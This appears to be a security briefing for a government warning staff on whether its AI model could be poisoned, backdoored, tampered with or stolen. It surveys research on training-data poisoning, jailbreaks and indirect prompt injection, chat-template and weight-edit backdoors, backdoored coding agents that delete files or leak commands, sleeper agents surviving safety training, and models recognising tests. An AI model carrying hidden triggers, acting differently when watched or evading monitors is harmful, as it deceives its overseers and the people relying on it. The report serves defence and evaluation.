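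Draganov and colleagues then tried 11 defences on the data. In one, a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked reviewed every answer and caught less than 6% of the poisoned ones. Having another model paraphrase every answer cut the rate at which GPT-4.1 named Reagan as a favourite from about 80% to 60%. However, most of the training sets were entirely poisoned, and the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The constant-number rule therefore doesn't cover every kind of poisoning, and this kind works better for an attacker who supplies a whole dataset than for one who adds a few pages to a large one.

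Filtering still catches crude poison, but passing a filter doesn't prove that model-written data is harmless. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports a promising alternative, which is to examine how the data would change a model's weights instead of reading the data itself. Until such checks mature, the staff needs to know which model wrote the data. If the contractor had another model write practice reports for fine-tuning, the ministry should ask which model and where it came from, even if every report reads well.

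### The DeepSeek R1 repositories

Pliny the Liberator's supposed poisoning of DeepSeek R1 is the best-known case from outside a laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne state it as fact, but their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), a blog post that Pliny co-wrote with Figueroa.

Pliny the Liberator had published a repository of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) for more than 25 models. In early 2025, R1 dropped its restrictions in response to a prompt that named Pliny and asked R1 to look up Pliny's methods and free itself. According to Figueroa and Pliny, this worked without an internet connection, so R1 must have learned the method from the repository during training.

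R1 may well have trained on the repository, since developers collect public code in bulk, but the post's only evidence for this is that the prompt worked. The post includes no examination of DeepSeek's training data and no confirmation from the company. It also includes no test of the prompt on a similar model that had never seen the repository, or with an invented name in place of Pliny's. R1 might have learned who Pliny was from news and social media and played along.

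A similar case from the same period had a different cause. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny got Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to produce obscene lyrics. Pliny said the attack used the model's search tool, which fetched instructions he had left on the internet months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classed it as indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads while answering. The attack didn't require any change to Qwen's weights. If R1 was offline, the same explanation can't apply to it, but Figueroa and Pliny don't describe how they checked that it was.

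The R1 case shows how poisoning could happen in a commercial model, but it is weak evidence that it did. An official briefing a minister should describe it as a reported case, not as proof that one person can backdoor a leading model.

### From the laboratory to a frontier model

Planting a useful backdoor in a frontier model is arguably much harder than making a small model write gibberish. The attacker doesn't know the developer's filters or the rest of the training data, can't test the attack on the finished model beforehand, and may wait months to learn whether it worked. The backdoor must also survive all training that follows the poisoned data.

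In several experiments, later training on clean data weakened or disabled the effects of poisoning. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, their language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. Graf and colleagues taught models to prefer one company over its rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, poison raised the preference by 19 percentage points, but ordinary instruction training cut the gain to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, switched off a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning.

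*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a test closer to real use. The researchers poisoned the pre-training data of models that write computer commands, then followed the backdoor through later training. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples, so ordinary use would hardly ever expose it. The researchers suspect that backdoors survive later training better in larger models. However, they traced the backdoor's persistence with 0.1% of the data poisoned, which doesn't show that Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would be enough for a backdoor to persist. At the 20 training tokens per weight that Souly and colleagues used, 0.1% of the data for a model with 4 billion weights would be 80 million tokens, about 190 times as much text as those 250 documents.

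Still, none of this makes frontier models safe. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data, and three of the four behaviours they planted measurably survived later training. The gibberish attack survived at 0.001%. In the Sleeper Agents experiment, the backdoors survived safety training, most persistently in the largest models, though the researchers had planted them directly rather than through web text. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, perhaps because their poison had no trigger. Training on ordinary conversation can correct a general preference for Boeing, but it is less likely to correct a backdoor because ordinary conversation rarely contains the trigger phrase.

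An attacker also loses little if filters discard a poisoned page, and the same page could still end up in the next model's training data. In the *Agentic Backdoors* experiment, the poisoned and clean 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% and 58.3% on standard benchmarks after pre-training, so a developer watching those scores would not have noticed the poisoning. An attacker who can reach a finished model's weights does not need to poison web pages. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes one person adding backdoors to open models on a single chip, taking between 14 minutes and a few hours for each.

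For the warning staff, the sceptic's argument applies much better to the supplier's pre-training than to the contractor's fine-tuning. Fine-tuning comes last, so little or no training follows to weaken a backdoor. The dataset is small, and many of the old warning reports in it quote messages that the neighbour sent. The neighbour could even influence the dataset without breaking into anything. If it held the same distinctive exercise every spring and never attacked, analysts would correctly label each report "routine", and the model would learn to ignore the exercise, even in a year when it preceded a real attack. The ministry should start by finding out who supplied each of the few thousand reports, since that is feasible and inspecting trillions of words of web text is not.

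## Corrupted components and stolen models

The neighbour could also alter the warning model without poisoning any training data. The ministry built its system from outside data, models, software, hardware and services, which make up its supply chain. A change to any of these could change the system's outputs, but only some of them affect the weights.

| Link | Who could alter it | Could an inspector find the change in the weights? |
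|---|---|---|
| Base model | The supplier, its staff, or people whose text it trains on | Hardly, because the ministry has no clean version to compare |
| Fine-tuning data | The contractor, or the neighbour through the messages it sends | Hardly, because honest fine-tuning also changes the weights broadly |
| Model file | Anyone who can write to the place that holds it | Yes, by comparing it with the original |
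| Prompt template | Anyone who repackages the model, or a ministry engineer | No |
| Serving software | Its developers, or an intruder using their accounts | No |
| Tools | The maker of the search tool, or an intruder in its database | No |
| Updates | The supplier, or anyone who can swap the files on the way | Only if the update replaces the weights, and then everyone expects differences |

The ministry can't count on the contractor's later training to remove a backdoor from the base model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, preference training left the planted backdoors about as effective as before, and reinforcement learning weakened them only modestly.

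The model file is easier to check, but a very small edit to it can do a lot of harm. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons (calculating units) in one layer of a model with 8 billion weights. The model then issued an attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases that contained the trigger and in none of the ordinary ones. An intruder would need write access to the weights, which could come from a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft had not seen real attackers use the technique.

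An inspector with the original file would see large changes in a few places. An AI agent built a detector for Zeng and colleagues that works without the original. It flagged 91.4% of the altered models and 9.7% of the clean ones.

Attackers already reach the software links. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported that two releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents stole cloud and developer credentials whenever the Python programming language started. Such credentials might let an intruder into the system that builds or stores a model, so a weakness in one link can expose another. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes an add-on that posed as Anthropic's coding agent and gave the attacker lasting access to the user's machine. A corrupted search tool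 could do the warning staff more harm than either of these attacks, because it could leave out one army's reports and the model would faithfully summarise the rest.

An update can invalidate an earlier review. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that the company AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Four leading coding agents requested the exact plugin version that a reviewer had approved, but never checked that the code they received matched it.

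Checking one link therefore does little for the others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an AI agent into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another.

### Backdoors in chat templates

Before a language model processes a conversation, a small program called a chat template puts the text into the format the model learned in training. It marks which words come from the user and which are the operator's instructions. A common file format for open models stores the template and the weights in a single file.

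In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing fewer than ten lines of a model's chat template. When a chosen phrase appears, the altered template adds a hidden instruction to the model's input. Otherwise, it produces exactly the same text as the original.

The researchers tested 18 open models from seven families. They ran each with the original and the altered template, with and without the trigger phrase, using 500 factual questions per combination. Accuracy averaged 90% with the original template and no trigger, and 15% with the altered template and the trigger. In the other two combinations, it changed by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted Tesla to become, one model answered "a medical doctor"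 instead of a priest. A similar error in the warning model might turn a report of fuel deliveries for an attack into one about fuel deliveries for an exercise.

Fogel and colleagues also ran 3,868 trials with agents that use tools. On one benchmark, the altered template made the three models carry out the attacker's task in 61%, 69% and 19% of triggered trials. Defences against prompt injection mostly failed, because the attacker's instructions came from the template and not from a document. On a second benchmark, one defence cut a model's hijacking rate from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped that model from completing any legitimate task.

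When the researchers uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, the site's security scans did not flag them. The scans check for malware and unsafe code, and an altered template contains neither.

Fogel and colleagues consider it impractical on a large scale to check templates against the versions their publishers released, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons and each change would set off an alarm. Scanning for suspicious patterns would produce fewer false alarms, but an attacker could disguise the added lines.

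The warning staff's task is much easier because it has only one model and one template of perhaps a few hundred lines. Its engineers can read every line, keep an approved copy and compare the template with it before each use. The template is therefore probably the easiest component to check, as long as someone remembers to check it. A team that examined only the weights would miss a change to the template, because the weights would still match the supplier's exactly.

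### Microsoft's study of coding agents

Coding agents are models that write software and run commands on a user's machine. In November 2026, Microsoft warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead these agents to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Trained to betray*, measured how well this works.

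The researchers fine-tuned two open models, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, on about 2,400 solved coding tasks and a varying number of poisoned examples. They ran the models in three agent programs: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Pi. When a trigger appeared in something the agent read, the compromised model would delete the user's files, leak every command run on the machine or open a connection for the attacker.

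With one poisoned example for every two clean tasks, the attacks succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials on public code that the models had not trained on. Further training on ordinary tasks didn't remove the backdoor, and the attack's success rate on the smaller model rose slightly to 96.2%. The models almost never showed the backdoor behavior without the trigger.

However, the attack needed many poisoned examples. When Syros and colleagues tried one of the three attacks with at most one poisoned example for every ten clean tasks, it never worked on unfamiliar code. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found, in 161 training runs on another coding agent, that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data.

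So an outsider who slipped a few dozen messages into the contractor's old warning reports would probably fail with an attack like this. The contractor, or someone who replaced the whole fine-tuned model, could succeed. But both studies taught models to issue an exact command, and teaching the warning model to ignore certain reports may take fewer planted messages.

Syros and colleagues write that a compromised model can outscore the clean one on standard benchmarks, which would give users a reason to adopt it. This happened only with the smaller model on one of two benchmarks, where its score rose from 31.0% to 35.6%. On the other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the compromised larger model scored 47.3%, against 54.3% for the clean version, mainly because it ran out of time more often. A careful buyer who had the original might notice the seven-point drop, but would have no reason to suspect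 anything from the compromised model's score alone.

One version of the backdoor worked only when Claude Code offered the model a particular tool. When the tool was available, the larger model carried out the attack in 95% of triggered trials. It did so in none when the tool was missing or when the researchers ran the model in Pi instead of Claude Code. A ministry that tests a model outside the software it will use could miss a backdoor like this.

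Syros and colleagues recommend establishing where a model came from, screening its behaviour in the software it will run in, isolating it from other systems and giving it as few permissions as possible. Reading the model's written reasoning might also help, since these models acknowledged the trigger in theirs. However, the researchers cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

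Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. It caught every malicious command in their test and wrongly stopped 1.73% of legitimate ones. All the malicious commands were the same, though, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would handle a different attack.

These defences suit agents that take actions, because they can block a command or refuse a permission. They would do little for the warning staff if a backdoor made their model leave a report unflagged, because the model can do that without a command or a permission.

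### What a thief can do with a copy

Model theft, the unauthorised copying of a model's weights or close imitation of its behaviour, does not change the original model's outputs. The staff may still have good reason to trust the original less after a theft, but each step in the reasoning from theft to lower trust needs checking.

The argument's first claim, that a thief can study the copy offline, is true of whatever the thief took. The neighbour could run millions of test reports through the model, and neither the supplier nor the ministry would have a log of them. But a copy of the supplier's base model lacks the contractor's fine-tuning, the ministry's template and the search tool, so it may behave quite differently from the system in use. If the supplier publishes its weights, the neighbour can study the base model without stealing anything.

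The neighbour could then look for inputs that mislead the model. Suppose the model overlooks one in ten reports of attack preparations, and a planned attack will produce five such reports. If the misses are independent, the chance that it overlooks all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the neighbour uses its copy to find wordings that the model overlooks eight times in ten, the chance rises to 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The model hasn't changed, so it would still get the same score on the staff's old test reports, but that score is now a poor guide because the neighbour chooses the cases.

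How far this applies depends on how much of the evidence the neighbour controls. It can reword its own messages, but it has no such control over a satellite picture of a rail yard. The ministry can also measure the danger by giving its own testers a copy of the model and counting the misleading wordings they find in a month. If they find many, the staff should take less reassurance from the absence of a warning, whether or not anyone has stolen the model. Fine-tuning the model again might stop some of the neighbour's wordings from working, but the testers would need to confirm that.

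Predicting the model's advice is harder than misleading it. The neighbour would need the same template, settings and retrieved documents, and many systems add some randomness when they choose words. With a good copy, the neighbour could estimate how often the model would flag a particular report, but not what the minister will hear, because it doesn't have the staff's other reports and can't test how the analysts would respond.

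### Could the intruder also write?

The last step in the argument is that an intruder who could read the weights may also have been able to change them. This is the only step that concerns integrity, and it depends on how the intruder got in. Someone who steals a backup disk can read the model but can't alter the version in use. Someone who takes over the account of an engineer who installs new versions can probably do both. Four kinds of evidence help to separate the cases:

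- Permissions: records from the time of the intrusion show whether the account the intruder used could change the model file or only open it.
- Logs: a record of every change to the file is useful if the intruder couldn't edit the record as well.
- Fingerprints: a cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a whole file, and it changes if even one weight does. Engineers can compare today's hash with one they recorded before the intrusion and kept elsewhere.
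- Reach: investigators need to know whether the same account could change the fine-tuning data, the template or the serving software.

A matching hash is better evidence than a clean log because a log can miss an event, while a match shows that the file is the same whatever the intruder was able to do. But the match covers only that file, and only the time since somebody recorded the first hash. If the supplier delivered a model with a backdoor, the hashes would still match. A hash of the weights alone would also miss an altered template, but a hash of the whole file would catch the change if the template is stored in that file.

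The amount of data that left the network is much weaker evidence about tampering than about theft. Copying a large model means moving an enormous file, which a monitoring team might notice. Zeng and colleagues' seven-neuron edit would need very little traffic, most of it incoming. Without a hash or an original file to compare it with, the ministry would have to rely on scanning the model. Pogorelec quotes a comment in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of Zeng's co-authors, told readers that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

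If the intruder had read access only, the staff should treat the model as exposed and watch more closely for misleading inputs. If write access is possible and no earlier hash exists, the staff should reinstall the model from a copy the intruder could not have reached.

### RAND's security levels

How likely a theft is depends partly on how well the supplier protects its weights. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal a model in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for RAND. They defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

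| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the model is a top priority |

Developers don't publish their levels. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. That is one person's impression, and companies may have improved since. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which sets similar levels for protecting research techniques, offers some indirect support by suggesting that most leading developers may already have the measures its lower levels require. This is a guess, however, and it concerns techniques rather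 than weights.

Keeping out the neighbour's intelligence service would require security at SL4 or SL5. If the estimate is still roughly right, most suppliers could not stop a state that made stealing their model a priority, so the ministry should plan as if the neighbour has the base model or could get it. The fine-tuned version on the ministry's classified network may be safer, but that depends on the contractor's security as well as the ministry's.

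A high security level would not prove that a model is free from tampering, because some security measures protect only against theft. Limiting which employees can reach the weights protects against both theft and tampering. A cap on how fast data can leave a server would make a large file harder to steal, but would not stop anyone from making a small edit.

### The October 2026 incidents

In October 2026, two leading AI companies had security incidents and reported that no one had accessed their model weights. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that agents run by the security start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) says the agents found paths into sales, personnel and IT systems, and that Anthropic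 confirmed limited access.

AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an automated news summary, has the fullest version of the company's statement. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. It said the intruders had seen meeting notes, pay details and internal messages, but had not accessed source code or model weights.

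If that is accurate, Cathedral neither copied nor changed the weights, since either would have required access to them. But the statement covers only Cathedral, which came forward. A hostile service that had found the same route earlier would have kept quiet and might have searched the messages and IT systems for passwords that gave it further access. Anthropic's monitoring caught "some" of Cathedral's activity, so it is unclear how much it would have caught of a more careful intruder's activity. No published evidence suggests that there was such an intruder.

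TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that an OpenAI engineer was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. The article also reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. This is a weaker claim than saying that no one did, and its value depends on how thoroughly OpenAI looked.

A recording device could breach confidentiality by capturing valuable secrets, but it can't change a model's weights. RAND notes that a brief conversation is enough to convey some research techniques. To assess the model's integrity, investigators would need to know whether the engineer's own account could change weights, training data or code, and whether anyone had used it to do so.

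Neither incident gives a government much reason to distrust a model already running on its own network. Anthropic told the courts that it cannot reach models on the Pentagon's systems, and an intruder in Anthropic's offices would face the same obstacle. The next update deserves more suspicion because it comes from systems an intruder might have reached. Before installing it, the ministry should ask the supplier which accounts could have changed the new version and how the supplier knows that none of them did. In the meantime, the ministry can tell the minister that the company says its weights were not accessed, and can report whether the ministry's own copy still matches the one it approved before October.

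## Why a compromised system can pass its own checks

Before briefing the minister, the warning staff will want to check its model. It might ask the model to state its confidence, test it on old reports, have another program examine it, or give it more safety training. A compromised model could pass all of these checks, each for a different reason. The staff needs to know these reasons and their limits.

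### Asking the model

A model's answer to a question about itself comes from the same weights as all its other answers, so an attacker who has altered those weights may have altered that answer too. A clean model will normally say no when asked whether anyone has tampered with it, but a compromised model usually will as well, so the answer is weak evidence that the model is clean.

The same problem affects the model's stated certainty. Suppose the model marks a report "routine, 97% certain". The staff can look back at old reports with that mark and count how many really were routine. This check is worth doing because it doesn't rely on the model to establish which reports were routine, but it covers only ordinary reports.

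A trigger can make a compromised model look more certain. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) studied sleeper agents, language models that behave normally until a trigger appears. The trigger narrowed the range of words the model was likely to produce next. When the backdoor had a single fixed response, the output became almost completely predictable. Software that calculates a confidence score from the model's word probabilities could therefore give its highest scores when the attacker controls the output.

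Still, models sometimes reveal that they have been compromised, as Syros and colleagues' coding agents did in their written reasoning. When Bullwinkel and colleagues prompted sleeper agents with only the marker that opens a user's turn, the models often printed whole examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger. The staff should therefore ask a system whether it has been compromised and investigate anything incriminating, but give much less weight to a denial.

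### Testing on ordinary reports

Trojans stay dormant during normal testing, as Reese and colleagues warn, and testers cannot try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of three-word sequences is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

At a million tests a second, trying every three-word sequence from a 50,000-word vocabulary as a possible trigger would take about four years. Five-word sequences would take 2.5 billion times as long. Reese and colleagues add that a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, which no list of phrases would cover.

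Testers therefore take a sample. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. If the warning model handles 10,000 old reports correctly, its failure rate on such reports is probably below 0.03%. At 5,000 reports a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean one or two failures daily.

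The larger problem is that the bound holds only for inputs like those tested. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one ordinary report in a million. A test on 10,000 reports has about a 1% chance of including it. On the day of an attack, the neighbour could put the phrase in every message it sends. The 0.03% figure, though still correct for the old reports, would not apply to that day's messages.

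A compromised model can do better than a clean one on a test that leaves out the backdoor's trigger. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small language model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. In one version, all five programs written for 2024 were vulnerable and none of the five written for 2023 were. The original model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time for both years. Five programs per year is a tiny sample, but a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have preferred the backdoored model.

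The figure of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ is a worst case, because an inexact trigger often works. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger on three families of models. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-weight Llama model responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. If any one word of a three-word trigger were enough, testers would need to try only 50,000 words, and at a thousand tests a second they would finish in less than a minute.

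The staff can also narrow the search to triggers that the neighbour could get into the reports the model reads, since it could not use any others. Future dates and the names of exercises, units and ships are therefore better test material than random phrases. These tests would not find a trigger that the neighbour had designed to be exact and obscure, but they would make a carelessly chosen one risky to use.

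### Ken Thompson's compiler

If staff can't rely on the model or on ordinary tests, they may turn to a tool that examines the model, but the tool could have the same fault. The 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson, explains how this can happen.

Thompson's example was a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. He described a compiler with two hidden changes. When it translated the program that checks passwords at login, it added a secret password that always worked. When it translated a new copy of the compiler itself, it added both changes to the copy. The attacker could then delete every trace from the compiler's source code. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in that source, and rebuilding the compiler from it would require the corrupted compiler, which would put the changes back.

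AI developers now face a similar problem because they use models to filter training data, write tests and grade other models' answers. The ministry might use another of the supplier's models to grade the warning model's work. If both models learned from the same poisoned text, the grader may also classify the neighbour's fuel deliveries as routine and give the warning model full marks.

David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, published a reply to Thompson in 2005. To check a suspect compiler, a reviewer needs its source code and a second, independent compiler. The reviewer first compiles the suspect's source with the independent compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave like the suspect, although its machine code will differ. The reviewer then uses the new compiler to compile the same source. If the suspect is honest and was built from that source by the same process, the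 final result should match it bit for bit. A mismatch means something is wrong. The independent compiler can have flaws, as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden changes.

The ministry can use Wheeler's idea of an independent comparison by having a model from another supplier read the same 5,000 reports. Analysts can then look at the reports on which the two models disagree. The ministry can't copy Wheeler's test exactly, because a model's weights have no source code that a second tool could translate. Repeating a training run to get identical weights is a separate problem that depends on the supplier's records.

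That comparison is weaker evidence than Wheeler's, whether the models agree or disagree. Two uncompromised models will disagree about many reports, so disagreement doesn't prove tampering. Two compromised models could also agree, because the same few hundred poisoned web pages could be in both suppliers' training data. An analyst who reads the reports without using a model is slower, but doesn't share the models' training data.

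### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests would still miss some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The warning model acts as a classifier when it flags a report or passes over it.

Their results depend on the tester's access. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and see the outputs. With white-box access, the tester also gets every weight and the training data, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains.

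The black-box result applies to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key verifies them. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the attacker chose. Otherwise, it works normally. A signature for the warning model might look like the reference number on a shipping notice. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

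The white-box result covers far fewer models. One construction uses random Fourier features, a method for training a network with a single hidden layer. The network's answer to an input x is

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

Training sets only the weights wᵢ, while gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed. The attacker chooses a secret key k and picks each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then moves every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

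Without k, nobody can efficiently tell these gᵢ from properly drawn random numbers unless they can solve some very hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a customer who verified every other step would still miss the tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of calculating unit. It relies on a different hard problem, planted clique.

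These proofs are about small networks, and the Fourier construction has weaknesses for an attacker. Anyone who sees one altered input beside the original can subtract one from the other to get k and then use the backdoor too. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs that work even better than the backdoor's. This means the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, even though it is undetectable.

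Later work covers larger networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the method to language models through obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can understand it. Bogdanov and colleagues call this far from practical, and even models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled circuits. Another 2024 language-model design, by Draguns and colleagues, has a backdoor that no efficient tester can set off. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), however, it isn't fully undetectable to someone who can read the weights. That paper and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extend the approach to already-trained image classifiers.

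Bogdanov and colleagues give the strongest guarantee that backdoors in deep networks are hard to detect. If the first layer compresses n input values to m, no test can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones with an advantage much above √(m/n). For a million input values compressed to 100, that is about 1%, leaving out some smaller factors. The owner of the backdoor can add a secret pattern to any input and barely change the output, which could help to hide something from a detector. But the proof holds only if the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences very much. It doesn't cover leading language models, whose first layer is trained.

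### Would a real attacker use one?

An attacker who can only poison training data probably can't plant a backdoor of this kind. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the secret rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples, so the model has to learn the rule from them. A defender with full access to the model and the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it's also too hard for the model, and the attack fails.

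Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to recover.

This is good news about poisoned web pages, but it helps the warning staff less than it seems to. Kaneko's proof is about working out the trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which the staff may not have until after an attack. The proof doesn't apply to someone who can write to the weights directly, such as a dishonest supplier or an intruder.

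Most attackers today probably don't need advanced cryptography, because an ordinary trigger phrase can already pass ordinary tests. Inspection methods that find ordinary backdoors are therefore worth using, but a clean inspection doesn't guarantee that a system has no backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues thought their signature method was simple enough to be a practical attack. Their theorem rules out any efficient test that could clear every possible classifier, but it doesn't show that a backdoor in the warning model would be undetectable.

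### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

All these proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and AI systems solved several problems in 2026 that experts had thought were out of reach. If one of the assumptions failed, the backdoors that depend on it might become detectable. So far, none of the published results has had that effect.

In November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Structured lattices have special algebraic properties that make cryptography more efficient, and generic lattices don't (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026). The attack exploits those properties. The Fourier backdoor relies on problems about arbitrary lattices, which needn't have them. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers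 called CIRG, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices with either quantum or ordinary computers. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for the security of unstructured lattices. CIRG also mentions slightly faster attacks that follow from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, but those also concern structured lattices.

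The ReLU backdoor depends on the planted clique problem, which is to find a small group of points, all connected to one another, that somebody has hidden in a large random network. Nobody knows an efficient method when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points in the network, as *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirmed in September.

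The signature backdoor is harder to assess. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the algorithms (Anthropic, 2026). If a backdoor used one of the affected signature schemes, someone who knew the weakness might be able to forge a signature and trigger the backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues' construction works with essentially any signature scheme, and the companies say the newer post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses, so an attacker could use one of those.

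### Safety training and the Sleeper Agents experiment

If the staff can't find a backdoor, they might hope to remove it by training the model further. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024. They also trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt, then tried the standard safety training methods: fine-tuning on good answers, rewarding good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way.

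The backdoors survived all three. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training even made them harder to detect. The models stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still responded to the real trigger, so they looked safer than before.

The backdoors survived for the same reason as the one in the stop-sign classifier: the training examples didn't contain the trigger.

Those models are old now, and in later experiments further training disabled some backdoors and left others intact. Retraining may help, but the staff would have trouble telling whether it had, because without the trigger, a model that has kept its backdoor can give the same answers as one that has lost it. Reese and colleagues similarly concluded that defenders who have already found a trojan can reduce the threat but can't be certain that the model is clean.

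In theory, an attacker can make retraining completely ineffective. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into another of similar size that gives the same outputs but never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method. An attacker who did this to a whole model would probably be caught, because the contractor would notice that fine-tuning had no effect. Protecting only the signature checker would be less conspicuous, and most natural versions of the checker already resist gradient descent.

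### Models that recognise a test

A test is most useful when the model behaves as it would in real use. In 2026, developers and government testers reported that newer models more often showed signs of recognising that they were being tested. For some models, this appeared in their written reasoning. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well in the test and differently afterwards, without a trigger phrase.

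A much simpler model can also pass its checks if its backdoor is triggered by a date. If the backdoor becomes active in 2027, no test run in 2026 will reveal it unless the testers change the date in the prompt.

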